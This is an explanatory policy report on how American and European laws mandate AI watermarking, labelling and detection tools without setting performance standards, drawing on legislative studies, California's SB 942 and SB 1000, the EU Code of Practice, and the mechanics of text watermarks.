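# AI safety techniques that lawmakers treat as solved, and what the research says

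## How a law shows that it takes a technique for granted

AI safety techniques are methods for preventing harm from artificial intelligence or tracing it afterwards. Watermarking puts a detectable pattern, usually imperceptible to people, in the text, pictures or sound that an AI system produces. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. Content filters block harmful requests and answers. A bias audit compares a system's results across groups such as sexes or races. Legislators have written all of these techniques into laws and bills on AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports one American state law on AI in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024.

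A law that requires a technique reflects a judgment about whether the technique can feasibly do what the law demands. The law treats the technique as solved when it sets no level of performance, makes no provision for failure, or accepts the technique's use as proof of safety. This does little damage if the technique is reliable, but otherwise a company can comply fully without reducing the harm, while the public believes that somebody has dealt with it.

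### Bills, statutes, codes and guidance

How much a legal text reveals about lawmakers' beliefs depends on the kind of text. A bill is a proposal that a single legislator can introduce, and most bills fail. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collected 43 legislative documents on marking AI content, of which seven became law. A statute is a bill that has passed through the whole legislative procedure and binds the people it covers.

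A bill's wording on a technique can change a good deal before it becomes law. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, traces a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill originally required validation that such tools were "free of bias". Some opponents denied that the bias existed, and there was also dispute over whether the validation was technically and logistically feasible. The sponsor fell back on transparency, and the final statute, which passed without a dissenting vote, opened the tools' documents to public inspection but no longer required proof of fairness. Someone who read only the first draft would conclude that Idaho's legislators took bias testing for granted, while someone who read only the statute would not learn that they had considered requiring it and backed away.

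A code of practice describes ways to meet a duty that a statute imposes. For example, companies may choose whether to follow the European Commission's code on marking AI-generated content, but the transparency duty in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, binds them either way. Official guidance is advice from a public body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and carries no penalty for ignoring it. One policymaker interviewed for *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) called voluntary commitments "all bogus" and said that companies love NIST because nobody enforces its advice. Executive orders direct government agencies, and a later president can withdraw them. Donald Trump did so in 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order, which had named watermarking.

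A statute is the best evidence of what a legislature as a whole was willing to assume, because many people had the chance to object to it. But the statute may be incomplete without the code or guidance, since legislators often leave the technical detail to those.

### Four signs in the wording

Legislators rarely state that they believe a technique works, so a reader has to infer it from what the text requires and what it leaves out. Four features of the text help with this.

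The clearest sign is that the law sets no measurable level of performance. California's AI transparency law, SB 942, calls for a disclosure in AI-made content that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. The phrase doesn't specify how many marks must survive, or after which edits. But statutes commonly leave the numbers to somebody else, as Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) point out in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. The US Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollutant levels, and the Americans with Disabilities Act leaves the standard for websites to the rules made under it. So a missing number in a statute means little until one has checked the rules, standards and codes under it. Nemecek and colleagues checked for watermarks and found that neither the statutes nor anything under them yet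 defines robustness (how well a technique keeps working when content or inputs are changed) in quantitative terms.

Another sign is that the law makes no provision for the technique's failure. It might lack an appeal for people whom a detector wrongly accuses, or a duty to report the cases the detector missed. In California's hearings on another bill, AB 853, industry argued that provenance data can disappear for harmless reasons such as compression. This data is a signed record of a file's origin and edits that travels with the file. If a law orders websites to display the record but has no rule for files that have lost theirs, viewers may mistake an AI-made picture with no record for a photograph.

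Some laws also count use of the technique as compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a system complies once it meets the official European standards. If a standard requires only the presence of a watermark or a filter, rather than a measured result, a developer can gain that presumption without showing that the technique works.

The last sign is that nobody has the job of checking. According to Jacobson and colleagues, Colorado's 2021 statute on insurers' use of algorithms requires companies to test their own systems and report on themselves, without enforcement. By contrast, under American rules for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, accredited private laboratories test each module against a published standard. NIST then validates the result and enters it in a public register, and government purchasing depends on that validation.

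A single sign is weak evidence that a law takes a technique for granted. Inspectors may strictly enforce a law that has no numerical requirement, and a law without inspections may cover a technique that hardly ever fails. Several signs together are stronger evidence.

### Three levels at which a technique can work

Most of these techniques can work under some conditions and fail under others. A watermark may be detectable in a file straight from the generator, after ordinary handling such as compressing a photograph or rewording a paragraph, or, hardest of all, after someone has tried to remove it. Fábrega and colleagues distinguish the last two as "honest" and "adversarial" robustness when they code legislative texts.

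A small experiment by Nemecek and colleagues shows how far the levels can diverge. They tested one watermarking scheme each for text, audio, images and video, all from Google or Meta, and generated five watermarked outputs with each. They then made two altered versions of every output. They paraphrased or summarized the texts, changed the speed of the audio and video or added noise, and applied JPEG compression or noise to the images. For text and audio, the detectors found the watermark in nine of the ten original outputs but only one of the twenty altered versions. For images and video, they found it in all ten originals and nineteen of the twenty altered versions.

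Five outputs per medium are far too few for a reliable rate, and the text and audio came from openly available models standing in for the commercial products. The text scheme was also marginal from the start, with its four successful detections scoring between 0.520 and 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52. Still, the difference between media is large enough to matter to a legislator. Watermarks survived everyday use in nearly all the images and videos in this test and in none of the texts.

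None of those edits was designed to remove a watermark. Someone who wants to remove one can use the same edits, choose whichever damages it most, and try again. So a technique that fails after ordinary handling also fails against an adversary, but surviving ordinary handling doesn't show that it would withstand one.

The level a law needs depends on whom it targets. If it is meant to label pictures by people who don't intend to deceive, the label only has to survive ordinary handling. A law against fraudsters and makers of sexual deepfakes needs the hardest level, because they have a reason to remove the label. The same levels apply to techniques other than marking. A content filter may block a harmful request in plain words, but miss it when it is casually reworded or when someone deliberately tries to evade the filter. A bias audit can be correct for the data the auditor received, but out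 of date for next year's applicants, and worthless if the vendor has tuned the tool to pass.

### Wrong alarms, missed cases and base rates

A detector or filter can flag something it shouldn't (a false positive), such as a student's own essay as AI-written, or miss something it should flag (a false negative). Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces false negatives but adds false positives, so a law that requires "detection" without mentioning either error leaves the trade-off to whoever sets the threshold.

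What a flag is worth depends on a further number, the base rate, which is the share of all cases that really are what the detector looks for. Take 10,000 texts of which 5%, or 500, are AI-written, and a detector that catches 90% of those. It flags 450 AI-written texts and misses 50. Suppose it also has a false-positive rate of 1%, so that it flags 95 of the 9,500 human texts. That makes 545 flags, of which 95, or about 17%, are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 5% it flags 475 human texts, and about 51% of its 925 flags are wrong. In general, for a base rate *b*, a catch rate *t* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of wrong flags is

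*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*].

If half of the texts were AI-written, only about 5% of the same detector's flags would be wrong, with the same 5% rate. A detector can therefore get excellent results in a test on an evenly mixed sample and still do badly in a school where few pupils cheat.

Requiring only "accuracy" gives no protection either. In the example with the 5% false-positive rate, the detector classifies about 95% of all texts correctly, but most of the texts it flags are flagged wrongly. A program that never flagged anything would also be right 95% of the time.

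Developers have treated false positives as a serious problem. OpenAI built a watermark for text but at first held it back. Fábrega and colleagues list OpenAI's stated reasons: even a low false-positive rate was a concern, the watermark could stigmatize non-native speakers who use language models legitimately, and it was easy to remove.

### Other readings of the same words

A vague mandate does not always mean that lawmakers wrongly believe a technique works. SB 942 and Article 50 of the AI Act both require durable marking only as far as is technically feasible. Drafters who were certain of the technique would not have needed this qualification, so it is good evidence that they had heard of the technique's limits. But the duty remains weak because, without an agreed measure of what is feasible, a company can install a weak watermark and claim that nothing better was possible.

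Legislators may also be deliberately demanding more than engineers can deliver. This approach, called technology-forcing, sets a legal standard that current technology cannot meet so that industry will develop the means to meet it. Legislators who do this know that the technique falls short, so they are not taking it for granted. But such a law needs a figure and a date, so that engineers have something to reach and regulators have something to enforce. A duty to be "robust" that includes neither gives them very little. Technology-forcing is therefore an implausible explanation for a law that sets no figure.

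A more ordinary explanation is political. In the state debates that Jacobson and colleagues studied, soft requirements such as notices and consent attracted votes from both parties, while firmer ones split them. In 2021, Illinois considered whether employers who screen applicants with AI should report the race and ethnicity of those they interview and hire. A Republican supporter described the measure as "dipping our toe in the water". It had no enforcement provisions, which looks like the fourth sign but may reflect only what could win enough votes, rather than confidence in the method. Some lawmakers also regard early rules as provisional. One policymaker in Leibowicz's interviews pointed out that a legislature can always amend the rules it passes.

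### What lawmakers have told researchers

The obvious way to choose between these readings would be to ask the lawmakers. Few researchers have, and the direct evidence is thin.

The largest survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to showing whether officials take one technique, bias auditing, for granted. It covered 1,028 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Asked which policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050, 52% favoured auditing hiring systems for bias, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so about a third of the sample answered any one of these questions. More important, the questions measured only support, and an official can favour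 an audit while doubting that it finds much, or without having thought about the matter. A little over half said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI.

State legislators, who write the American laws in question, are harder to reach. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and got 129 responses, or about 2%. Of those who responded, 45% would support requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. The survey predates ChatGPT and most of the current bills. A more recent poll of Ohio's legislature, which Axios reported in *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), had 40 respondents and six questions on AI use and policy. The published results cover matters such as whether regulation should be federal or state, but include no findings on any safety technique.

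British evidence is similar. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 108 members of Parliament in May 2023 for the policy network Appraise. Only 23% felt they understood what AI implies for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), and 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate it, as UK Tech News reported in *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Legislators with little confidence in their own understanding could trust a technique too much or trust no technique at all.

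Records of debates avoid the problem of low response rates, but researchers have mostly searched them for other things. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to study how parties talk about AI and work. Their category of "regulation and restriction", which combines safeguards with moratoria and robot taxes, accounts for 21.8% of the responses that speakers proposed. The committee reports from 18 American states that Migineishvili and colleagues read are closer to lawmaking. They cover AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, but because committee reports are collective documents, they are a poor guide to what any one member believes.

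In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) reads the record of six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, and argues that senators often repeated the industry's claims without the caveats. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal named curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This is one scholar's qualitative reading, and Blumenthal may well have meant future uses. If caveats about watermarks or red-teaming are lost in the same way between testimony and legislation, that would help explain why laws take these techniques for granted. The study does not test this, since its three themes are AI's benefits, its supposed inevitability and national rivalry.

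The interviews by Leibowicz do concern a safety technique. Ten of the 23 interviewees were policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe, all recruited through personal referrals. They were not naive about labels for AI-made media. One thought people should have labels for the media they consume, as they do for food. Another objected that "synthetic or not" is the wrong question, because knowing this does not help a viewer decide whether to trust the content. But the specific doubts about how well watermarks and detectors work came from interviewees in industry, the media and civil society.

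## Labels and watermarks in American bills

Surveys and interviews provide little evidence of lawmakers' beliefs about watermarks, but researchers can count what is in the public texts that legislators draft. Fábrega and colleagues analyzed the contents of 43 legislative documents: 32 from 18 American states, ten from Congress, and the EU's AI Act. They searched three trackers of American AI legislation and the EU's repositories for texts published between January 1, 2022, and January 3, 2025, using terms such as "watermark", "provenance", "deepfakes" and "disclosure". For comparison, they added six non-legislative policy documents, including NIST guidance and two European Parliament briefings.

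Two of the researchers then coded the texts, recording which features each one had. They took the features from the documents themselves instead of a fixed list. Over six rounds, they worked through 31 of the 49 documents and drew up 56 codes, such as whether a text mentions how to detect a mark. Their agreement reached 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They coded the remaining documents independently. The main counts follow, and a document can fall under several headings.

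| Feature | Documents (of 43) |
|---|---|
| People who use AI must disclose it | 26 |
| Companies that provide AI models must mark the output | 14 |
| Government agencies must develop standards | 10 |
| Nobody may remove a mark | 7 |
| The disclosure must contain specified information | 29 |
| Rules on how a visible label must look | 24 |
| Robustness mentioned | 10 |
| Any other technical property mentioned, such as the false-positive rate | 0 |
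| No penalty mentioned | 22 |

These counts give the AI Act the same weight as HR 3831, a bill in Congress that required AI output to include a one-line disclaimer. Most of the 36 bills that failed did so because the legislative session ended, so their failure is not evidence that other members doubted the technique.

### Disclosure by users, mostly in politics

The most common duty applies to people who use AI to make something, and five of the seven enacted laws include it. It usually concerns political content, and 17 of the bills cover election communications and advertising. North Carolina's S 88, for example, would have required a statement on political advertisements created "in whole or in part" with generative AI. Wisconsin's law, A 664, covers content "substantially produced" with AI, while California's AB 2355 covers content that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person.

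The definitions matter because AI is now part of ordinary editing. Seventeen of the 43 documents cover any use of AI, which on a literal reading includes a spelling checker or a phone camera's automatic brightness correction. California's narrower test doesn't require a label on an obviously fabricated video, even though such a video can still do harm, as sexual deepfakes do.

Requiring users to add disclaimers can work for a campaign that puts its name on an advertisement, because officials know whom to fine. It does little against anonymous deception. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of having rigged the vote. Someone who makes such a recording has no reason to add a disclaimer. Violations are also harder to track than they would be under a rule for model providers, because the rule covers far more people.

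Legislators may still choose labels for reasons other than confidence that they work. Stronger measures against political deepfakes run into free-speech law. California passed three bills on the subject in 2024, and litigation has blocked two of them, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The two are AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, and AB 2839, which banned the distribution of some deceptive election material. The analysis reports no such block on AB 2355, which only requires a disclosure. Disclosure bills can still face free-speech objections. Louisiana's governor vetoed a labelling bill, S 97, citing the First Amendment and the need for further study of generative AI.

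### Why some output cannot carry a mark

All 14 documents that place the duty on model providers apply it to the model's output in general. Fábrega and colleagues point out that this requirement, read literally, can be impossible to meet. A text watermark works by steering the model's choice among acceptable wordings, so it only works when the model has a choice. A request for a single vowel has five possible answers, and a request for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick* has only one.

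This is a hard limit because a detector must treat at least one possible answer as marked to detect anything. If a request has *N* equally likely answers, the detector will therefore flag unmarked answers at least 1/*N* of the time. This false-positive rate is at least 20% for the single vowel and 100% for *Moby-Dick*. To keep it down to 1%, the request must have at least 100 equally likely answers.

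A mark that must carry information needs still more room. Giving each of a billion outputs its own number takes 30 binary digits, and text watermarks can typically hold only a few. A provider could add the information at the end of the text instead, but anyone could delete it, so the mark would not meet a requirement that it be hard to remove.

Computer scientists deal with this by defining a scheme's duty to embed a watermark as applying only under certain conditions, such as when the answer is long and varied enough. None of the 14 documents includes such a condition. A court might well read one into the law, but until that happened, each company would decide for itself which outputs were too constrained to mark.

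It can also be unclear who the provider is. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so the company that trained it may have no connection with the site that runs a modified version. Many people also use models through another company's application. If a bill simply binds "providers", it is unclear which of these companies is responsible for an unmarked picture.

### Exact about fonts, vague about robustness

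Of the 28 documents that require a perceptible label, 24 regulate how it appears, some in detail. Hawaii's H 1734 specified the size and position of the text, and Pennsylvania's H 2660 would have required a mark covering 30% of the content with at least 50% opacity.

The bills were much less precise about whether a mark would last. The ten documents that mention robustness describe it only in general terms, such as "permanent or unable to be easily removed" in an Illinois bill. But a mark that resists one kind of change may not resist another. One image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another does the reverse, and the Illinois wording gives a developer no basis for choosing between them. Six bills call for as much robustness as is technically feasible. That standard changes as research advances, and it conflicts with the quality of the content, since the most robust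 visible mark would cover the whole picture.

Fourteen documents require an imperceptible mark, but only two, California's SB 942 and AB 3211, mention any process for detecting it. Read literally, the other twelve would allow a mark that nobody can detect.

The seven documents that forbid removing watermarks could make offenders of people who didn't know a mark was there, because compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can destroy one. They could also catch researchers, who have to remove watermarks to measure how robust they are. Only Ohio's S 217 limited its ban to removal meant to conceal that AI made the content. The bans show that their sponsors knew marks could come off, since a permanent mark would need no such protection, but the sponsors seem to have overlooked how often this happens by accident.

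### The limits were in official documents

Fábrega and colleagues found these limits described in official papers from the same years, so drafters could have learned of them without reading computer science journals. A 2023 European Parliament briefing on AI and elections warned that paraphrasing can remove a text watermark and that watermarking may lower the quality of the text. Another Parliament briefing that year, on watermarking, covered false positives, removal, spoofing (making human work register as AI-generated), and the question of who should be allowed to run the detectors. NIST's 2024 guidance, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, listed five techniques for imperceptible watermarking with the drawbacks of each. It noted that compression, cropping or a simple find-and-replace could remove the mark left by one of them.

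The contrast has exceptions. Two of the six policy documents, from the agencies responsible for cybersecurity and for broadcasting, dealt with elections and barely discussed how marks fail. Biden's 2023 executive order defined watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove", which is as optimistic as anything in the bills. Fábrega and colleagues also caution that guidance and statutes serve different purposes, and a statute isn't expected to have the detail of a technical survey.

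Still, the contrast rules out the explanation that governments had no access to the facts. The case is strongest for the EU, where the Parliament's briefings appeared the year before it adopted the AI Act. It is weaker for the American states, because NIST's guidance came out after legislators had introduced some of the bills, and there is little reason to expect a Mississippi legislator to have read a European briefing. Some drafters may have known nothing about the limits.

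Other drafters may have known and left the matter to specialists, since ten of the documents order an agency to develop standards. A count of omissions doesn't show which drafters knew. Following one legislature over several years gives a better idea of what its drafters knew, and California has returned to the subject repeatedly.

### What California required

In 2024 California's legislature considered several bills on marking AI content. One ambitious bill, AB 3211 by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, did not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) describes the June version, which required "imperceptible and maximally indelible watermarks" containing provenance data. Read literally, "maximally" would put durability above every other property, including how the picture looks.

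SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, began with larger demands than those in its final text. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the March 2024 version required both visible and imperceptible marks on AI-generated content and made providers register with a state department. In a press release that year, *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, Becker's office said that the bill would give consumers "the ability to determine if materials have been generated by AI", a strong claim made without any of the qualifications in the final text.

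The enacted version, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), dropped the registration and made the visible label optional. It applied to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and imposed three main duties on their providers:

- **A visible disclosure on request.** Users must have the option of adding a clear label that identifies the content as AI-generated.
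- **A hidden disclosure in all cases.** The provider must embed its own name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, and a unique identifier.
- **A free detection tool.** Anyone must be able to upload a file or enter a link and assess whether the provider's own system created or altered the content.

Both kinds of disclosure had to be permanent or nearly so, to the extent technically feasible. The duties cover images, video and audio but not text, so providers avoid the worst problems of watermarking short or predictable answers. The hidden mark may hold a link to a web page with the required details, so it needs room for little more than an identifier. Fábrega and colleagues object that the required information may exceed what an imperceptible watermark can carry, but they illustrate this with text, which the law leaves out. Their objection therefore has less force against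 SB 942 than against a law that covers every medium.

Lawmakers most clearly took the technique for granted in the rules for the detection tool. The statute specifies how people reach the tool, what it may display and what personal data the provider may keep, but it doesn't limit how many marked files the tool may miss or how many unmarked files it may wrongly flag. The closest it comes to addressing failure is requiring the provider to collect user feedback and use it in any attempt to improve the tool.

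Each provider's tool also only has to recognize output from that provider's own system, so a person who wants to know whether a video is AI-generated may have to try one company's tool after another. If none of them finds a mark, the video could be real, could come from a system the law does not cover, or could have lost its mark.

The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If the lack of a detection tool counts as one violation a day, a full year without one would cost about $1.8 million, a trivial sum for the largest companies.

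### Two revisions in two years

AB 853, another bill by Wicks, amended the act before it took effect, moving the starting date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to check for provenance data in standard formats and show users what they find, and bars them from knowingly removing it. New cameras and phones must offer a similar record from 2028. Committee staff summed up the plan in three steps: label AI content "fake", label a good share of real content "real", and display the labels prominently.

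Becker had meanwhile introduced SB 1000 to revise the act again. His statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2026 conceded much more than the 2024 press release had. He wrote that some ways of marking content "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation" or certain changes to a file, such as compression and format conversion. People make these changes every day without meaning to hide anything. The committee's staff called watermarking a technology "in its infancy". They noted that common screenshot tools can remove a mark and that people can fake one so that genuine footage registers as AI-made.

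The bill became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect at once. The final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), still requires a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but the qualification about technical feasibility now applies to the entire duty to embed it. The text also renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which more accurately describes software that looks for a provider's own marks. It exempts minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and adjusting brightness, which deals with the phone-camera problem. It also requires provenance data to be in a format that works with widely adopted standards, because platforms could not otherwise read it.

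The sponsor and the committee staff had both described the weaknesses in writing, so ignorance can't explain this wording. Most likely, the legislature saw the marks as infrastructure that would improve with use. In August, Senator Josh Becker's office predicted in a release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), that the disclosures would become "increasingly detailed and resilient over time". The office also acknowledged that "transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud". This policy is defensible, but the statute sets no figure or date for judging whether the marks have improved.

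SB 1000 removed the law's threshold of a million users, partly so that people who download and modify open-source systems, where watermarking is weakest, would also have to mark their output. Fábrega and colleagues report that every existing watermark for open models is trivially removable, and that it is unclear whether a better one is possible. A small developer can therefore argue that no durable mark is feasible, and may well be right.

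### Early compliance

Journalists at Indicator made the first check on compliance, in an audit with the human rights group WITNESS soon after the law took effect in August 2026. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that the auditors chose 13 companies whose web traffic put them above the million-user threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified all the images made by the company's own AI tool.

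The missing tools are the more informative result, because the standard for the detection test was strict. Recognizing its maker's own images is about the easiest task for a detector, but a tool that had to recognize "all" of them would fail whether it missed one or most. The audit was not a legal finding. It relied on outside estimates of traffic, and the auditors may have missed a tool that a company had. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that Meta and Google did not respond when a reporter asked whether they were complying.

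Even so, more than half of the companies apparently lacked a tool that the statute plainly required, despite having had nearly two years to build it. Putting the tool online required no advance in watermarking, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse.

### Whether visible labels protect viewers

Most of the documents Fábrega and colleagues studied rely on labels that people can see or hear. The assumption is that viewers will be harder to mislead if they know AI made a video. Piedmont Exedra reports that Becker compared the disclosures to a "nutrition list", a comparison that also assumes people read the list and adjust what they consume.

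The official guidance was more doubtful. NIST found "limited consensus" on how to design labels and how effective they can be, and called for more research. According to a European Parliament briefing, users largely ignore typical notice-and-consent disclosures, the pop-ups that ask for permission to use data. The comparison with a label on a video is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that people will read the labels a law requires. Fábrega and colleagues report that the legislative documents did not discuss how users experience or understand disclosures.

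People may notice a label and still be persuaded by the advertisement that carries it. Suppose an advertisement blames a mayor for closed factories and shows an AI-generated picture of one. The label identifies the picture as AI-generated, but the persuasive part is the accusation, which may be true or false whatever the picture's origin. To test whether labels reduce persuasion, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the advertisement with or without the label, then compare the two groups' opinions of the mayor. Asking viewers whether the picture was AI-made would only measure whether they had read the label.

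Labels may also change how people see unlabelled content. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect: when some false news headlines carry a warning, people give more credit to those without one. Becker made the same argument against his own earlier law, telling the Assembly committee that visible labels create a "binary signal" that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either conclusion is justified.

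A missing label can mislead even a viewer who reasons correctly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 800 are photographs, 180 are harmless AI images and 20 are AI images made to deceive. If 90% of the harmless AI images are labelled and the deceivers remove all their labels, 838 pictures are unlabelled, and 38 of those (4.5%) are AI-made. Before labelling, 20% of all the pictures were AI-made, so the viewer is right to conclude that an unlabelled picture is less likely to come from AI, and has good reason to feel safer. But 20 of the 838 unlabelled pictures (2.4%) are deceptive, compared with 2% of all the pictures before labelling, so the risk of deception in an unlabelled picture has risen slightly.

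The size of this effect depends on how people respond, and the committee's analysis cites no measurement of that. SB 1000 nevertheless removed the option of a visible label. One supporter, the firm ForensicVB, argued that visible labels can hinder police work. It cited reports that offenders mark real images of child abuse as AI-generated in the hope that investigators will turn to other cases first. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, objected to the removal. It argued that a visible label is the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from, and that in the vast majority of cases this benefit outweighs the risk of misleading people.

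Both arguments are plausible, and they concern different viewers. An investigator or journalist can check a file with a verification tool, but people scrolling through a feed rarely will, so the hidden mark is of little use to them until the duties on platforms begin in January 2027.

Washington's HB 1170 mirrors California's earlier model, including the visible disclosures, as the advocacy group noted in its letter on SB 1000. Oscar Gonzalez reports in the trade publication Compliance Week that Washington's requirements begin in January and that Oregon and New York are likely to come next. Washington will start requiring the option of a visible label a few months after California's legislature decided that such labels could mislead.

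## The European duty to mark AI output, and the watermarks built to meet it

The European Union's marking law covers text, the medium in which watermarks are weakest, while California's does not. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that others can detect that the output is artificial. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

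The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until December 2, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, points out that the article exempts AI used only for an assistive purpose, but that nothing defines such a purpose. Correcting the grammar of a human-written text would probably qualify.

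### The Code of Practice

The article attaches no numbers to its four adjectives. Independent experts drafted the code that accompanies it, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which came out on June 10, 2026. It commits signatories to marking most audio, images, video and formatted documents with at least signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models work with), or roughly 150 English words. Many product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

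Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. For plain text, they may restrict it to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results could mislead other people. By February 2, 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, which would spare people from trying one company's tool after another, as they must in California. Companies can do this in ways such as sharing a detector or putting a public signpost in each file that shows which detector to use. Freshfields reports that the second draft required a publicly readable mark for audio, images and video, but the final version makes it one of several options.

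The Code explains the four adjectives without setting a threshold for any of them:

- **Effective:** people can get the detection results and understand them. The Code says outright that no quantitative metric applies.
- **Reliable:** the detector distinguishes the provider's output from other content with a low error rate when nobody has altered it.
- **Robust:** this performance survives alteration.
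- **Interoperable:** detection works across companies and systems.

Puccetti's study, completed five months before the Code, defines the same words differently. It uses "effective" to mean able to tell AI text from human text, and its definition of "reliable" includes resistance to forgery. A court interpreting the statute would find little settled usage to rely on.

Signing the Code is voluntary but has legal value. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate in July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signatories can therefore use its measures to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to show national authorities that their own measures are adequate, the European Commission explains. This comes close to accepting use of a technique as compliance, although the Code warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence, and authorities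 may demand a signatory's documentation and access to its detector. That documentation will mostly contain the company's own results, because signatories test against internal benchmarks until recognized ones exist. Numerical requirements could still be added later, since the Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years.

### Ordinary edits and deliberate attacks

Under the Code's robustness measure, marks and detectors must together "maintain intended performance levels" under both common alterations and attacks, to the extent technically feasible. In the detailed provisions, signatories "will ensure" that their marks are robust to typical processing, but only that robustness to attacks "is assessed".

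Of the three levels at which a technique can work, the Code firmly requires the one where the mark survives ordinary handling. It also specifically requires a test of the mark against deliberate removal. A company whose mark fails that test could argue that it has still complied with the clause, although the broad opening sentence gives an authority some grounds to disagree.

Even the ordinary level is demanding. For pictures and sound, the list of typical processing includes compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. For text, it includes swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Text watermarks survive these changes poorly, so most would fall short on a literal reading if not for the phrase about technical feasibility. Each company also chooses its own "intended" performance level.

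The experts who wrote the Code clearly did not consider marking a solved problem. They wrote in one recital that in most cases "no single marking technique suffices" to meet the four requirements, and in the measure on watermarks that these may be less reliable for text. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says more bluntly that no current technical solution meets all four. The statute, adopted two years earlier, lists text alongside pictures and sound as if the same duty suited them all.

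### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then normally uses a random number to choose one. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and readers will rarely care which one appears. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's watermark uses these low-stakes choices. It replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. The result looks just as random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match.

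Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players use successive digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as unpredictable to the players as with a die, but someone who knows pi could later recognize such a game from its list of moves.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. In its simplest form, the method has these steps:

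1. The program draws two candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give each word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text, and a random draw breaks any tie.
4. To test a text later, the detector recalculates the score of each token and takes the average.

The full method runs a knockout tournament among many candidates, with new scores in each round. In unmarked text the scores average about one half. In marked text the average is higher, because the winner of a contest between two different words has a three-in-four chance of scoring 1. If both draws produce the same word, there is no contest and the chance stays at one half. So if *c* is the probability that the two draws coincide, the expected score is

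1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4.

When two words are equally likely, *c* is 1/2 and the expected score is 0.625. When the model gives one word a 99% probability, the expected score is 0.505, almost the same as in unmarked text.

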